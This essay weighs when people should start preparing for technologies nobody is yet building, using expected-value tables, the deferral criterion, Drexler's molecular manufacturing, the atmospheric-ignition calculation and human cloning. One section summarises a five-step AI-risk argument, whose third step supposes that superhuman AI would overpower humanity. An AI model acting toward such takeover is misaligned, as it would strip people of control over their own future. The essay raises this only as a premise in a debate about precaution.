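# Preparing for technologies that nobody is building yet

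## The argument, and the reply that nobody is working on it yet

Some technologies are possible under the known laws of nature, and someone has described roughly what they would do, but nobody is trying to build them. People have long disputed how much thought such technologies deserve. Physicists faced the question in the 1930s over the release of energy from atomic nuclei. It has since come up over molecular manufacturing (machines that would assemble objects atom by atom), human cloning, artificial general intelligence (a machine with roughly the range of a person's intellectual abilities), quantum computers large enough to break present-day encryption, and mirror bacteria (organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life). Nuclear energy arrived within a decade or so. Large companies now openly pursue artificial general intelligence and quantum computers, but nobody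 has made a mirror bacterium.

One argument is that concern about a technology should begin before anyone starts building it. The usual reply is that concern can wait because nobody is working on it yet. Each position combines several claims, and any one of them can be false even if the others are true.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The technology is physically possible.
2. People may eventually try to build it, and may succeed.
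3. Success could do great or irreversible harm.
4. People can do something useful beforehand.
5. So the technology deserves some concern now.

A technology is *physically possible* if the known laws of nature allow it, whether or not anyone knows how to build it. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) uses "possible" in nearly the same sense, to mean consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Many useless or absurd devices would meet this definition.

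In premise 2, trying means making a *serious attempt*, which is a deliberate, resourced effort to build the technology by a route that informed people think could work. The boldest support for this premise is Bostrom's *technological completion conjecture*, which holds that if research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give. Anyone who accepts the conjecture and expects research to continue can replace "may" with "will". But the argument needs only a *non-negligible probability*, one large enough that a decision should take it into account, though people disagree about how large that is.

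Premise 3 needs its own support even if the technology is certain to arrive. As Bostrom points out, obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it. Irreversible harm matters more than its size alone suggests, because it rules out the usual method of waiting for the first accidents and learning from them.

Premise 4 connects a belief about the future to a decision today, because a disaster that nobody can do anything about calls for no preparation, however certain it is. But it does not justify the word "now" in the conclusion. If people could do the same useful work equally well twenty years later, they would lose nothing by waiting, and they might do it better with more knowledge. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that delay does harm. The most obvious way it can do harm is by leaving too little time to prepare. *Preparation time* is how long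 the protective measures take from the decision to start until they work. *Warning time* is the interval between a recognised sign that the technology is coming and its arrival. If preparation time is longer than warning time, people who wait for the sign will not have working protection when the technology arrives.

### What "some concern" can mean

The conclusion is vague, and much of the disagreement comes from that vagueness. At least five levels of concern are possible, each requiring more resources than the last.

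The easiest form of preparation is for people in the relevant fields to know of the possibility and keep it in mind. This takes hours rather than money, but loud talk about a distant possibility can lead to disappointment, and then to budget cuts for the people doing the ordinary work. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who complained in 2013 that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades".

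The next grade is cheap study, in which a few people are paid to work on the problem. For example, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) reports that in August 2015 two of the institutes studying the subject, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each had an annual budget of about $1 million, and that Elon Musk had given $10 million for grants to researchers. The grade above is monitoring, in which someone checks the field at regular intervals for agreed signs of change and has a person to tell if they appear.

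Costly preparation means putting defences in place, such as stockpiles, replacement infrastructure or trained staff, for an event that may never happen. The last grade is *advance restriction*, a ban, moratorium or norm that people adopt before the technology exists or before anyone uses it. Its main drawback is the loss of the good things that the restricted research would have produced, which does not appear in any budget.

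Policymakers already recognise grades of this kind. In 2000, the European Commission set out its approach to the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may act against a hazard before the science is settled. According to CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, the Commission's options ranged from a legally binding measure to a research project or a recommendation, and it accepted that sometimes the right response is not to act. It also wanted measures to be proportional to the chosen level of protection.

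People who appear to disagree about a technology may have different grades in mind. In the same 2015 post on AI researchers, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared the published views of "skeptics" and "believers" about the dangers of AI. On his reading, both camps thought that a couple of bright people should start on preliminary aspects of the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research, but they put these two points in opposite order. Alexander sided with the believers and had a reason to make the gap look small, though he conceded serious differences over how quickly to act. Still, LeCun, whom he calls probably the most vocal sceptic, said that even a very unlikely and very distant risk called for thought, precautionary measures and guidelines.

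### Why the cheap end needs less

Grades can be compared using *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology would do $100 billion of damage if it arrived and nobody had prepared, and that the chance of this is 1%. The expected damage is $1 billion. A protective measure is worth buying if the expected damage it averts exceeds its cost. If *p* is the chance of the damage, *D* is its size, *s* is the share of it that the measure would avert and *c* is the measure's cost, this condition is *p* × *s* × *D* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*s* × *D*).

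| Measure | Cost | Share of damage averted | Expected saving at a 1% chance | Chance at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap study | $2 million | 1% | $10 million | 0.2% |
| Costly preparation | $3 billion | 50% | $500 million | 6% |
| Advance restriction | $20 billion of useful related research lost | 80% | $800 million | 25% |

At a 1% chance, the study returns five times its cost, while the other two measures lose money even though each would avert far more damage. A person can therefore consistently accept the argument for study and reject it for a ban. A good case against a ban is not a case against study, though people can easily miss this in public debate.

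The cheap grades of preparation can be justified at a lower probability than the expensive ones, and they also require less evidence on other points. A small study is justified if nobody has shown the technology to be impossible, it might do harm, and the study might teach somebody something. Stockpiling against the technology requires positive reasons to think it would work and some idea of what it would do. Restricting it also requires showing that the likely harm outweighs the likely benefit and that the restriction would hold against people who want to evade it. The cheap grades also improve the estimates on which the expensive ones depend. Even a study that finds the technology impossible is worth the money, because everyone can then stop worrying about it.

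This reasoning depends on the 1% in the study's row, which is a guess about what thinking in advance can achieve. If the true figure is 0.1%, the study costs $2 million and saves only $1 million in expectation, so its low cost doesn't justify it. The total cost would also be high if the same argument were applied to everything that physics permits, since ten thousand studies at $2 million each come to $20 billion.

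If *D* is large enough, almost any measure passes the test at almost any probability. Some people therefore favour *small-probability discounting*, which means treating outcomes below some probability threshold as if they could not happen. Others would still count small chances when the stakes are high. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, another supposed sceptic whom Slate Star Codex quotes, said that the stakes in AI justified "investing time and effort to be proactive" even if the chance of the worst scenarios was low.

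### Alexander's five steps

About a week after the post on researchers, Alexander published a short, five-step version of the whole argument as it applies to AI on Slate Star Codex.

1. If humanity does not destroy itself first, it will eventually create AI at the human level.
2. Progress will then continue, and will eventually reach AI far above that level.
3. If such AI comes into existence, it will eventually overpower humanity so completely that human survival depends on whether its goals fit with human ones.
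4. Useful research done today can improve the chances of getting those goals right.
5. Since the research can start now, it probably should, because leaving it until the need is clear and present is unwise.

He was over 95% confident in each of the first three steps and around 50% confident in each of the last two. The high figures are less bold than they look, because the first step is conditional on humanity's survival and none of the first three has a date. A person could agree with all three and expect nothing to happen for five hundred years. These steps are still stronger than the general argument needs, since Alexander predicts success and premise 2 requires only a chance of it. His fifth step also supplies the missing assumption about delay.

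If each figure is conditional on the steps before it, and the 50% applies to each of the last two, the whole chain has a probability of a little over 21%. That is too low to justify believing the conclusion, but when the harm in question is the end of humanity, it is high enough to justify a measure that takes few resources, which is what Alexander had in mind. He asked for "armchair work" by people in philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and AI, which he thought could make progress because the early problems were philosophical, and he said he did not want to sink civilisation's entire resources into the problem.

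The example is useful because the main resistance to his argument came from people who granted that the danger was real but wanted to put off dealing with it. By his account of an earlier discussion, nobody seriously wanted to challenge the first three steps. Readers objected to the last two, and many saw no point in worrying about AI *now*. Under the new post, however, one commenter called step 3 the weakest, arguing that overpowering humanity would mean solving many problems that nobody can solve just by thinking very hard.

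### The deferral criterion

Stated as a rule, their position is the *deferral criterion*, under which concern about a technology can wait until people are actively working on it. In the best-known expression of this attitude, recounted in *Superintelligence FAQ*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The rule has attractions. It spares everyone the ten thousand studies. It also relies on the judgement of people who know the field and would profit from building the technology. If none of them is trying, that may well be because they can see it would not work. And it postpones the effort until there is something definite to examine. But people who invoke the rule can mean at least three different things, and each needs a different answer.

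One reading of this reply is that the technology is improbable. On this reading, nobody is working on it because it cannot work or because nobody would want it, so premise 1 or premise 2 fails. The absence of work is evidence of that, and the question is how strong the evidence is.

The reply could also mean that the technology may well come, and may well be dangerous, but not for a long time. Someone who says this accepts the first three premises and relies on a claim about timing. For that claim to succeed, the time left must be longer than the time needed to prepare. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answers people who put superintelligent machines centuries away by saying that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop, and that the machines may come sooner than expected. The first point is only a possibility, and he doesn't estimate how long the mechanisms would take.

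People can worry about a technology early without predicting that it will arrive soon. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did much to spread worry about AI, and MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying he did not assume a big breakthrough was close. In a later post about a survey of AI researchers, Slate Star Codex observed that popular accounts conflate how soon AI will arrive with how risky it is, although past research had found only a modest correlation between expecting AI soon and rating its risks as high.

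The remaining reading is that nobody can do anything useful yet, which denies premise 4 for now. Alexander's commenters suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to solve the problem of hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies could not read them. A person can hold this view while thinking the technology is both likely and near, in which case the view is a gloomy one.

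Yampolskiy's catalogue of objections to AI risk puts these positions in separate categories, with "Too Far" among objections about priorities, "Superintelligence is Impossible" among technical objections, and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" among objections to safety work. The Mars comparison mixes them. According to a reply reproduced in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), the comparison suggests that the risk is easily managed, that it is far in the future, and that people are unlikely even to try. If the risk is easily managed, that is another reason to wait, since a problem with a quick remedy needs little preparation at any date.

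However it is interpreted, the deferral criterion also requires someone to notice when to stop waiting. They need a *seriousness marker*, an observable event that people take to show that a field has moved from speculation to a serious attempt. This might be a published design, a large budget, or a working component. If the marker appears only when the technology is nearly finished, or if the builders keep it secret, even people who follow the criterion faithfully will start preparing too late.

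### The judgements, in order

Someone deciding whether to prepare for a particular technology therefore has several judgements to make. Their order matters because a firm "no" early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Is the technology physically possible, and how good is the evidence?
2. How likely is it that someone will make a serious attempt, and succeed?
3. Is that probability large enough to count, given the stakes?
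4. If nobody seems to be working on it, how much should that lower the estimate?
5. Which events would show that the field had become serious, and who is watching for them?
6. Does preparation take longer than the warning is likely to last?
7. Is there work that would be useful this early, before anyone knows the design?
8. Is the case strong enough for restriction, or only for one of the cheaper grades of concern?

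## Showing that the technology is physically possible

People who say that physics allows a technology may mean that something like it already exists, or only that nobody has proved it impossible. These claims justify very different amounts of preparation.

### Kinds of evidence

The best evidence is a working example in nature. Birds showed that objects heavier than air could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane, and human brains show that ordinary matter can think. But an example is only good evidence for things that closely resemble it, so nobody could have concluded from birds that an aircraft could carry four hundred passengers across the Atlantic.

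A derivation from established theory is nearly as good as an example found in nature. Nobody has found a mirror bacterium, but the forces that govern chemistry treat a molecule and its mirror image almost identically. A cell made entirely of mirrored parts should therefore work like an ordinary cell, given nutrients it can use, although the derivation doesn't show how to make the first one.

A bounded design calculation is weaker evidence. An engineer specifies a device, makes pessimistic assumptions about heat, friction and errors, and shows that it would still work. Each step may be standard physics, but the conclusion holds only if the engineer has thought of everything that could go wrong, which is hard to be sure of before somebody builds a prototype.

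The weakest evidence that a technology is possible is that nobody knows of a physical law that forbids it. This counts for something if competent people have looked hard for a conflict with physical law and found none, but for almost nothing if they haven't looked. A technology can be impossible even when no known law forbids it. Perpetual-motion machines were always impossible, but physicists knew of no law that forbade them until they established the conservation of energy in the nineteenth century. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture can't be used to show that a technology is possible, because it covers only possible technologies.

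Proving a technology impossible is also harder than proving it possible, which takes only one working design. To prove it impossible, someone must rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of.

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) distinguishes what is physically possible from what is technically possible, meaning what humans can build. He complains that nanotechnology enthusiasts assume anything physically possible is also technically possible.

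### Drexler's case for molecular manufacturing

In a 1981 paper and his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed *molecular assemblers*, devices that would guide chemical reactions by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right positions. He expected enormous benefits, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. His 1992 technical book *Nanosystems* included a design for a factory that would fit on a desk. He summarised that design in a 2003 exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* published as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Rudy Baum (2003).

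In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid until they collide. In Drexler's factory, conveyors and positioning devices would bring them together, a process he called *mechanosynthesis*. Molecules that should not react would rarely meet. He calculated that the machinery could reliably carry out millions of steps a second. Larger machines would then join the small parts into bigger ones, up to the size of everyday objects.

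He expected very high output because a moving part that is a million times smaller and travels at the same speed completes its stroke a million times as often. A kilogram of such machinery could therefore process a million times as much material each second.

Drexler cited the machinery of living cells as a natural precedent, especially enzymes, which speed up particular reactions, and ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions. Ribosomes show that molecular machinery can follow instructions and help to make more machinery of the same kind. But they work in water, with a narrow range of materials, and add at most tens of building blocks a second, so they are not evidence that a dry machine could build with diamond at megahertz rates. Drexler relied on his design calculations for that claim, and compared them to physicists' work on nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan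 Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### Smalley's objections and the official reviews

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, and he was a leading advocate of nanotechnology. In his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he argued that Drexler's robots would never arrive. The passages that Hal Finney (2001) copied into an online discussion give two reasons. First, to put one atom in place, a machine would also have to control all the atoms around it, in a region about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and there would be no room for enough fingers because they would be made of atoms too. Second, the fingers would be sticky and would often fail to release an atom in the right spot.

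Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. It would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours without help, and he noted that enzymes and ribosomes don't need fingers either. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes need water and that biology can't make silicon crystals, steel or copper. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes, and that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond by other reactions. In his last letter, Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

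Smalley's objection about the short list is much better than his objection about fingers, because it applies to what Drexler proposed and experiments could settle it. It does not justify saying "never", since Smalley had not shown that the list was short or that a short list would be useless. He also treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow.

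Drexler's supporters made the opposite mistake. The New Atlantis (2004) said that nobody had sustained a scientific case against his version of nanotechnology since he first explained it rigorously. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reproduces a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had found no scientist willing to endorse Smalley's claim about water. Even if both statements were true, they would not show that his design works.

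Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating machines of this kind were possible. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council gave a more careful answer. It accepted that people could make theoretical calculations about such systems, but thought nobody could yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the models.

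As of late 2026, researchers can move single atoms around on a surface with the tip of a microscope and design proteins unknown in nature, but still nobody has built Drexler's factory. Living cells prove that a wet and fairly slow kind of molecular manufacturing is possible. Nobody has shown whether the fast, dry kind is possible.

The difference matters because the worst fears go well beyond what cells demonstrate. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in a rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct. He wrote that the mature technology "will enable" robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves, feed on dirt or other organic matter, and could eat up the biosphere. Bacteria already copy themselves and feed on dirt, which shows that much of this description is physically possible, but nothing in nature shows that a robot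 could outcompete everything alive.

### When the "if" disappears

Bostrom's "will" is an example of a habit that Nordmann attacked five years later. A writer begins with a technology that might be possible ("if") and ends with a consequence that people must attend to now ("then"), dropping the doubt along the way. One of Nordmann's examples is the claim that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, people need to prepare for an age of global abundance. In another, a writer turns the reasonable thought that withholding immortality might be like murder if anyone could provide it into an accusation against people who doubt that research can achieve it.

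He thought this did harm mainly by presenting a remote possibility as foresight and by using up scarce ethical concern on futures that may never come, when existing technologies such as electrical brain stimulation need it. He also thought that some questions about enhancing human beings were unintelligible, but that objection does not apply to molecular manufacturing. His model of good practice was the response to global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it.

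Nordmann accused Bostrom in particular of reversing the burden of proof. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom had said that it was at least as unwarranted to assume that artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, as to assume the opposite. He concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom was treating the two outcomes as equally likely because neither was certain. Nordmann was right that ignorance is no reason to give something even odds, but Bostrom concluded only that the possibility deserved consideration, which doesn't require even odds.

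The most direct reply to Nordmann is to keep the "if" and assign it a probability, as an expected-value calculation does. Someone who spends a little on studying a 1% chance of disaster is not treating the disaster as inevitable. But the probability still needs evidence, and making one up only hides the lack of it.

Others have defended speculation without claiming that it predicts anything. Armin Grunwald concluded that it has a place in thinking about future technologies if people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but that it belongs to exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can reveal values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Nordmann had already conceded much of this, since he was happy for people to discuss molecular manufacturing as a thought experiment.

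His point about scarce attention is harder to answer. Brey (2021) also warns that speculations about future technology are often so wrong that ethicists may explore the wrong issues. If so, early study may avert only a very small share of the harm.

But Nordmann was too sceptical in at least one case. Paralysed patients using a brain-computer interface to spell out words had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, and a workshop suggested that they might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann criticised this extrapolation and denied that any existing trend led to such speeds. The workshop's date was wrong, but in 2023 two American teams reported decoding attempted speech from brain implants at roughly 60 to 80 words a minute, perhaps half the speed of ordinary conversation.

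Nordmann's test was to look at the visions behind research that already has funding, which is close to the deferral criterion. But he also wanted people to ask how credible the claims about a technology were. His critics could agree that someone should check the "if", whether the technology is possible, before anyone puts much effort into the "then", what would follow from it. Physicists on the Manhattan Project checked the "if" first.

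### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat the surrounding air and make it fuse too, until the whole atmosphere had burned. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he raised the concern with other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Teller also had his colleague Emil Konopinski work on the problem.

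The physicists wrote up a version of the calculation in 1946, a year after the first test. It compares the rates at which hot air gains and loses energy. The air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it when fast electrons swerve past nuclei and give off radiation, which escapes because air is very transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

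"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" used figures that made disaster seem more likely wherever the true values were uncertain. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the report assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came into contact. It also assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, the figure for one of the more energetic possible reactions, and that all this energy would stay where it was released.

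Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which the physicists called the safety factor, fell to a minimum of about 1.6 at slightly over 10 million electronvolts, or roughly a hundred billion degrees. That figure already includes the pessimistic assumptions, and no bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The reaction would have needed a hot region about 57 metres in radius. Heating that much air would take all the energy from the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material, and the first bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, an Inside Science article that summarizes the report, adds that in a region that large, radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

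This argument for impossibility was much stronger than Smalley's, because it covered any temperature to which any bomb might heat the air and did not depend on the details of one design. But it could not cover every way air might burn, and the physicists admitted that some more complicated process remained a distant possibility. Seth Baum (2014) points out in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* that they ended by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations.

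Bethe said in 1991 that Konopinski's work had settled the question. Nobody now takes precautions against a bomb igniting the atmosphere or the sea, but outsiders took longer to reassure. In 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. Another scientist revived the fear about the atmosphere in 1975. In 1979 two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting an ocean would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the real oceans contain.

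Bostrom knows that ignition was physically impossible, but he still counts the first test as the first man-made *existential risk*, meaning a threat that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically limit its future. He argues that a risk can be real relative to what people know at the time, and that they have to act on their best current estimate.

On this view, a possibility is worth investigating if it isn't known to be impossible, at least when the stakes are as high as they were before the first atomic bomb test. Teller had described a specific mechanism that his colleagues could check by calculation, which took little effort compared with building the bomb. After they had checked it, the remaining risk was mostly that they had made a mistake.

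No such calculation exists for molecular manufacturing, because nobody has found an argument that covers every possible design. Whether it is physically possible therefore remains uncertain, and anyone deciding whether to prepare for it has to include that uncertainty when estimating the chance that someone will try to build it and succeed.

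## Estimating the chance that someone will try to build it

Physics allows far more devices than anyone will ever want. Someone will build a possible technology only if they want it, can pay for it and are free to try. Predicting a serious attempt therefore requires making claims about people as well as about nature.

### The technological completion conjecture

The boldest claim of this kind is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A capability is something people become able to do, such as crossing an ocean by air, and several different machines might provide it.

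Bostrom thinks neglect only delays a capability, for two reasons. People may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the neglected direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. If he is right about indirect routes, refuting one design is only weak evidence that the capability won't arrive. Even if Smalley's objections to Drexler's factory were right, chemists might still get similar products another way.

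Bostrom accepts that the conjecture could be false, because some possible capability might stay out of reach however long people worked on it, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed. Someone could also accept the conjecture but expect research to end before people obtain all these capabilities. Readers who find "all" too strong can instead accept his milder expectation that people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run.

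Some paraphrases make the conjecture much less plausible. The EA Forum entry *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out "important basic" and applies the claim to every technological capability that physics allows. In *Differential Technology Development*, Bostrom's former colleague Anders Sandberg explains why nobody could build everything. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of components, while any civilisation has finite resources and probably finite time. Ten kinds of part and thirty places to put them allow 10³⁰ arrangements. If eight billion people had each built one every second since the Big Bang, they would have built less than 1% of them.

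Sandberg calls this complaint uninteresting. He says what matters is whether an advanced civilisation can achieve all the significant capabilities, or could achieve a missing one if somebody needed or wanted it. His reply is sensible, but it weakens the claim, because a civilisation that could build something if anyone wanted it may never try.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) thinks that people will miss powerful technologies as well as trivial ones, because there are too many possible arrangements of matter and information to search. He calls this "almost obviously true", though only in a footnote. A missed technology would refute Bostrom only if no other technology provided the same important capabilities. Nielsen's point also matters little for a technology that somebody has already described, because people have already found the idea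 and only have yet to make it work.

### Examples chosen after the fact

Sandberg illustrates the conjecture with three old ideas. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and people built helicopters a few centuries later. Charles Babbage planned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and most of it had been built by 1991. In 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane described how genetic engineering might improve human health, and doctors now use gene therapy.

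The Babbage example needs correcting. The machine that London's Science Museum completed in 1991 was a Difference Engine, which calculates tables of numbers by a fixed method. Babbage's programmable machine was the later Analytical Engine, and nobody has built a complete one. Engineers instead built programmable electronic computers in the 1940s, so the corrected story is a good example of Bostrom's indirect route.

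These examples show that people sometimes carry out an old idea after a very long delay, but not how often this happens, because Sandberg chose them knowing how they had turned out. If past writers had described a thousand possible inventions, someone looking back could easily pick three striking successes whether people had eventually built thirty of them or nine hundred. A fair test would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, and count the failures too. The list would include militarily useful weather control, which by Sandberg's own account remains unrealised.

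Even that test could not refute the conjecture, because it has no deadline and its defenders can describe every failure as "not yet". Sandberg himself says that known ideas can go unused for long periods as "sleeping beauties" until somebody supplies the money or effort. He gives long-distance semaphore as an example.

Independent histories would be better evidence. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould doubted that evolution would take the same course if it started again, and the economist Matt Clancy asks a similar question about technology, whether a parallel humanity would have invented the wheel, steam engines or the internet. The nearest thing to an experiment is the long separation of the Americas from Europe and Asia. People on both sides invented farming and writing, which supports the conjecture. But people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines and, as far as archaeologists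 know, never built carts. They apparently had too little use for carts, perhaps because they had no animals to pull them.

### What makes an attempt more likely

The conjecture is about the very long run, but someone deciding whether to prepare usually needs an estimate for the next few decades. That estimate depends on who might want the technology and what obstacles they face.

| Factor | An attempt is more likely if | An attempt is less likely if |
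|---|---|---|
| Demand | Many people want the result, or a few want it badly | A substitute gives them most of what they want |
| Cost | Work in other fields is making the tools cheaper | Each try is expensive and usually fails |
| Capable actors | Many separate groups could do it | Only a few governments or companies could |
| Visibility | A small team could work unnoticed | The work needs large facilities or many participants |
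| Legal and moral barriers | Some places allow it and some colleagues approve | Participants risk prison or their careers |

The chance of an attempt depends heavily on how many groups are capable of one. If ten groups are capable and each has an independent 0.1% chance of starting this year, the chance that at least one starts is about 1%. With a thousand such groups, it is 63%. An attempt can happen even if nearly everyone thinks the project is a mistake, because only one group has to disagree. Sandberg, who calls this problem the unilateralist's curse, treats it as further support for the conjecture.

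The calculation assumes that the groups decide independently, but they often don't. If they all read the same discouraging results or fear the same scandal, a thousand groups may behave more like ten independent groups.

### Human reproductive cloning

Human reproductive cloning would produce a baby with almost the same genes as an existing person. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland made it look feasible with Dolly, a sheep born in 1996. They took the nucleus out of an egg, fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep, used electricity to start it growing, and placed the embryo in a ewe. The law professor Henry Greely writes in *Human reproductive cloning* (2020) that they had failed about 250 times before they succeeded.

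Soon after news of Dolly came out in February 1997, several people said they would clone a human. The fertility doctors Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos promised a clone within two years. Clonaid, a company founded by the Raëlian religious group, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 and claimed fourteen by 2004, but it never allowed independent tests. First Things' *attempts at reproductive cloning ongoing* (2006) reports that Zavos claimed to have tried cloning in several women without achieving a pregnancy.

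Some of these people may really have tried, but they probably did not make a serious attempt, because nobody then had a method that informed people expected to work. Cloned human eggs stopped dividing after a few rounds. In 2004 and 2005 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk said he had solved the problem, but his results were fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon succeeded in 2013, after years of work on more than 15,000 monkey eggs, and other laboratories quickly repeated the result. Mitalipov wanted stem cells for medicine and did not try to start a pregnancy. In January 2018 a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys, with two live births from about 80 embryos.

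By 2018, scientists had cloned human embryos and produced live young from cloned monkey embryos. Greely knew of nobody who had produced a baby from a cloned human embryo. He was more surprised that nobody had even announced a plan to, which he called "a real mystery".

Sandberg thinks restrictions on human cloning have held "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". Researchers can now get much of what they wanted from cloning in other ways, such as turning ordinary skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. The University of Edinburgh's *Celebrating Dolly the Sheep's legacy, 25 years on* says other technologies have superseded cloning and the Roslin Institute no longer does it. But a single rich and determined customer could pay for an attempt, and Greely points out that the world still has grieving parents, ambitious scientists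 and egocentric billionaires.

Law explains less of the decline in attention to human cloning than it seems to. Greely says that many countries have never banned human cloning, and that the laws changed little between the years around 2000, when it was widely discussed, and the quieter years that followed. The United States had no federal ban when The New Atlantis' *Part Four* reviewed its policy, though the Food and Drug Administration stopped Clonaid's work at a laboratory in West Virginia. Bans have not ended interest in editing the genes of embryos either. He Jiankui went to prison in China after producing the first gene-edited babies, but *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) describes a New York startup, Origin Genomics, that hopes to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks.

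Safety is a better explanation. If human cloning worked no better than the Chinese group's monkey cloning, each birth would take about forty embryos and three pregnancies, two of which would fail. Few women would agree to that, and few doctors would take part, even if it were legal. Dushyanthen's *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* says that cloning was still inefficient and costly in 2026. Yet the danger did not stop the early enthusiasts from announcing their plans, or He Jiankui from carrying out his.

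Stigma may deter people from trying to build a technology, but it also gives anyone who does try a reason to hide it. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* describes a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report that the founder of R3 Bio, a startup with billionaire backing, had pitched "brainless clones" into which ageing people could transplant their brains. The company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", though a cofounder reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions". In a later statement, reproduced in Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026), the company said that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture.

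Low demand is probably the main reason human cloning attracts so little effort, though not the only one. Embryo editing faces similar laws and disgust, but it still attracts scientists and companies because it offers parents a healthier child. Cloning offers a genetic copy, which few people want enough to accept the danger and scandal. The comparison is rough, since cloning also fails more often.

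As of October 2026, nobody has produced a verified human clone, and there is no good public evidence of a serious attempt. But people continue to work on parts of the technique. Companies clone pets, livestock and polo ponies, and say that their methods are getting safer and more effective. In South Korea, Clonell Therapeutics promotes treatments using cells from cloned human embryos in *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026). The company would grow the embryos for seven days and never implant them. Bostrom expects a neglected technology to become easy in this way, as people improve the tools for other purposes.

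Human cloning shows that a technology can go for years without anyone seriously pursuing it, even when it is famous, apparently feasible and within a private clinic's means. This doesn't refute the technological completion conjecture, since thirty years is a short time and Bostrom allows that people may never use a capability they have.

### From a yearly chance to a century

Small yearly chances add up over long periods. Suppose there is the same 0.5% chance each year that a serious attempt begins, if none has begun already. Each year then has a 99.5% chance of passing without an attempt, and the chance that fifty years all do is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78%. That leaves a 22% chance of an attempt within fifty years. Within a hundred years, the chance of an attempt is 39%. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of an attempt within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

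| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

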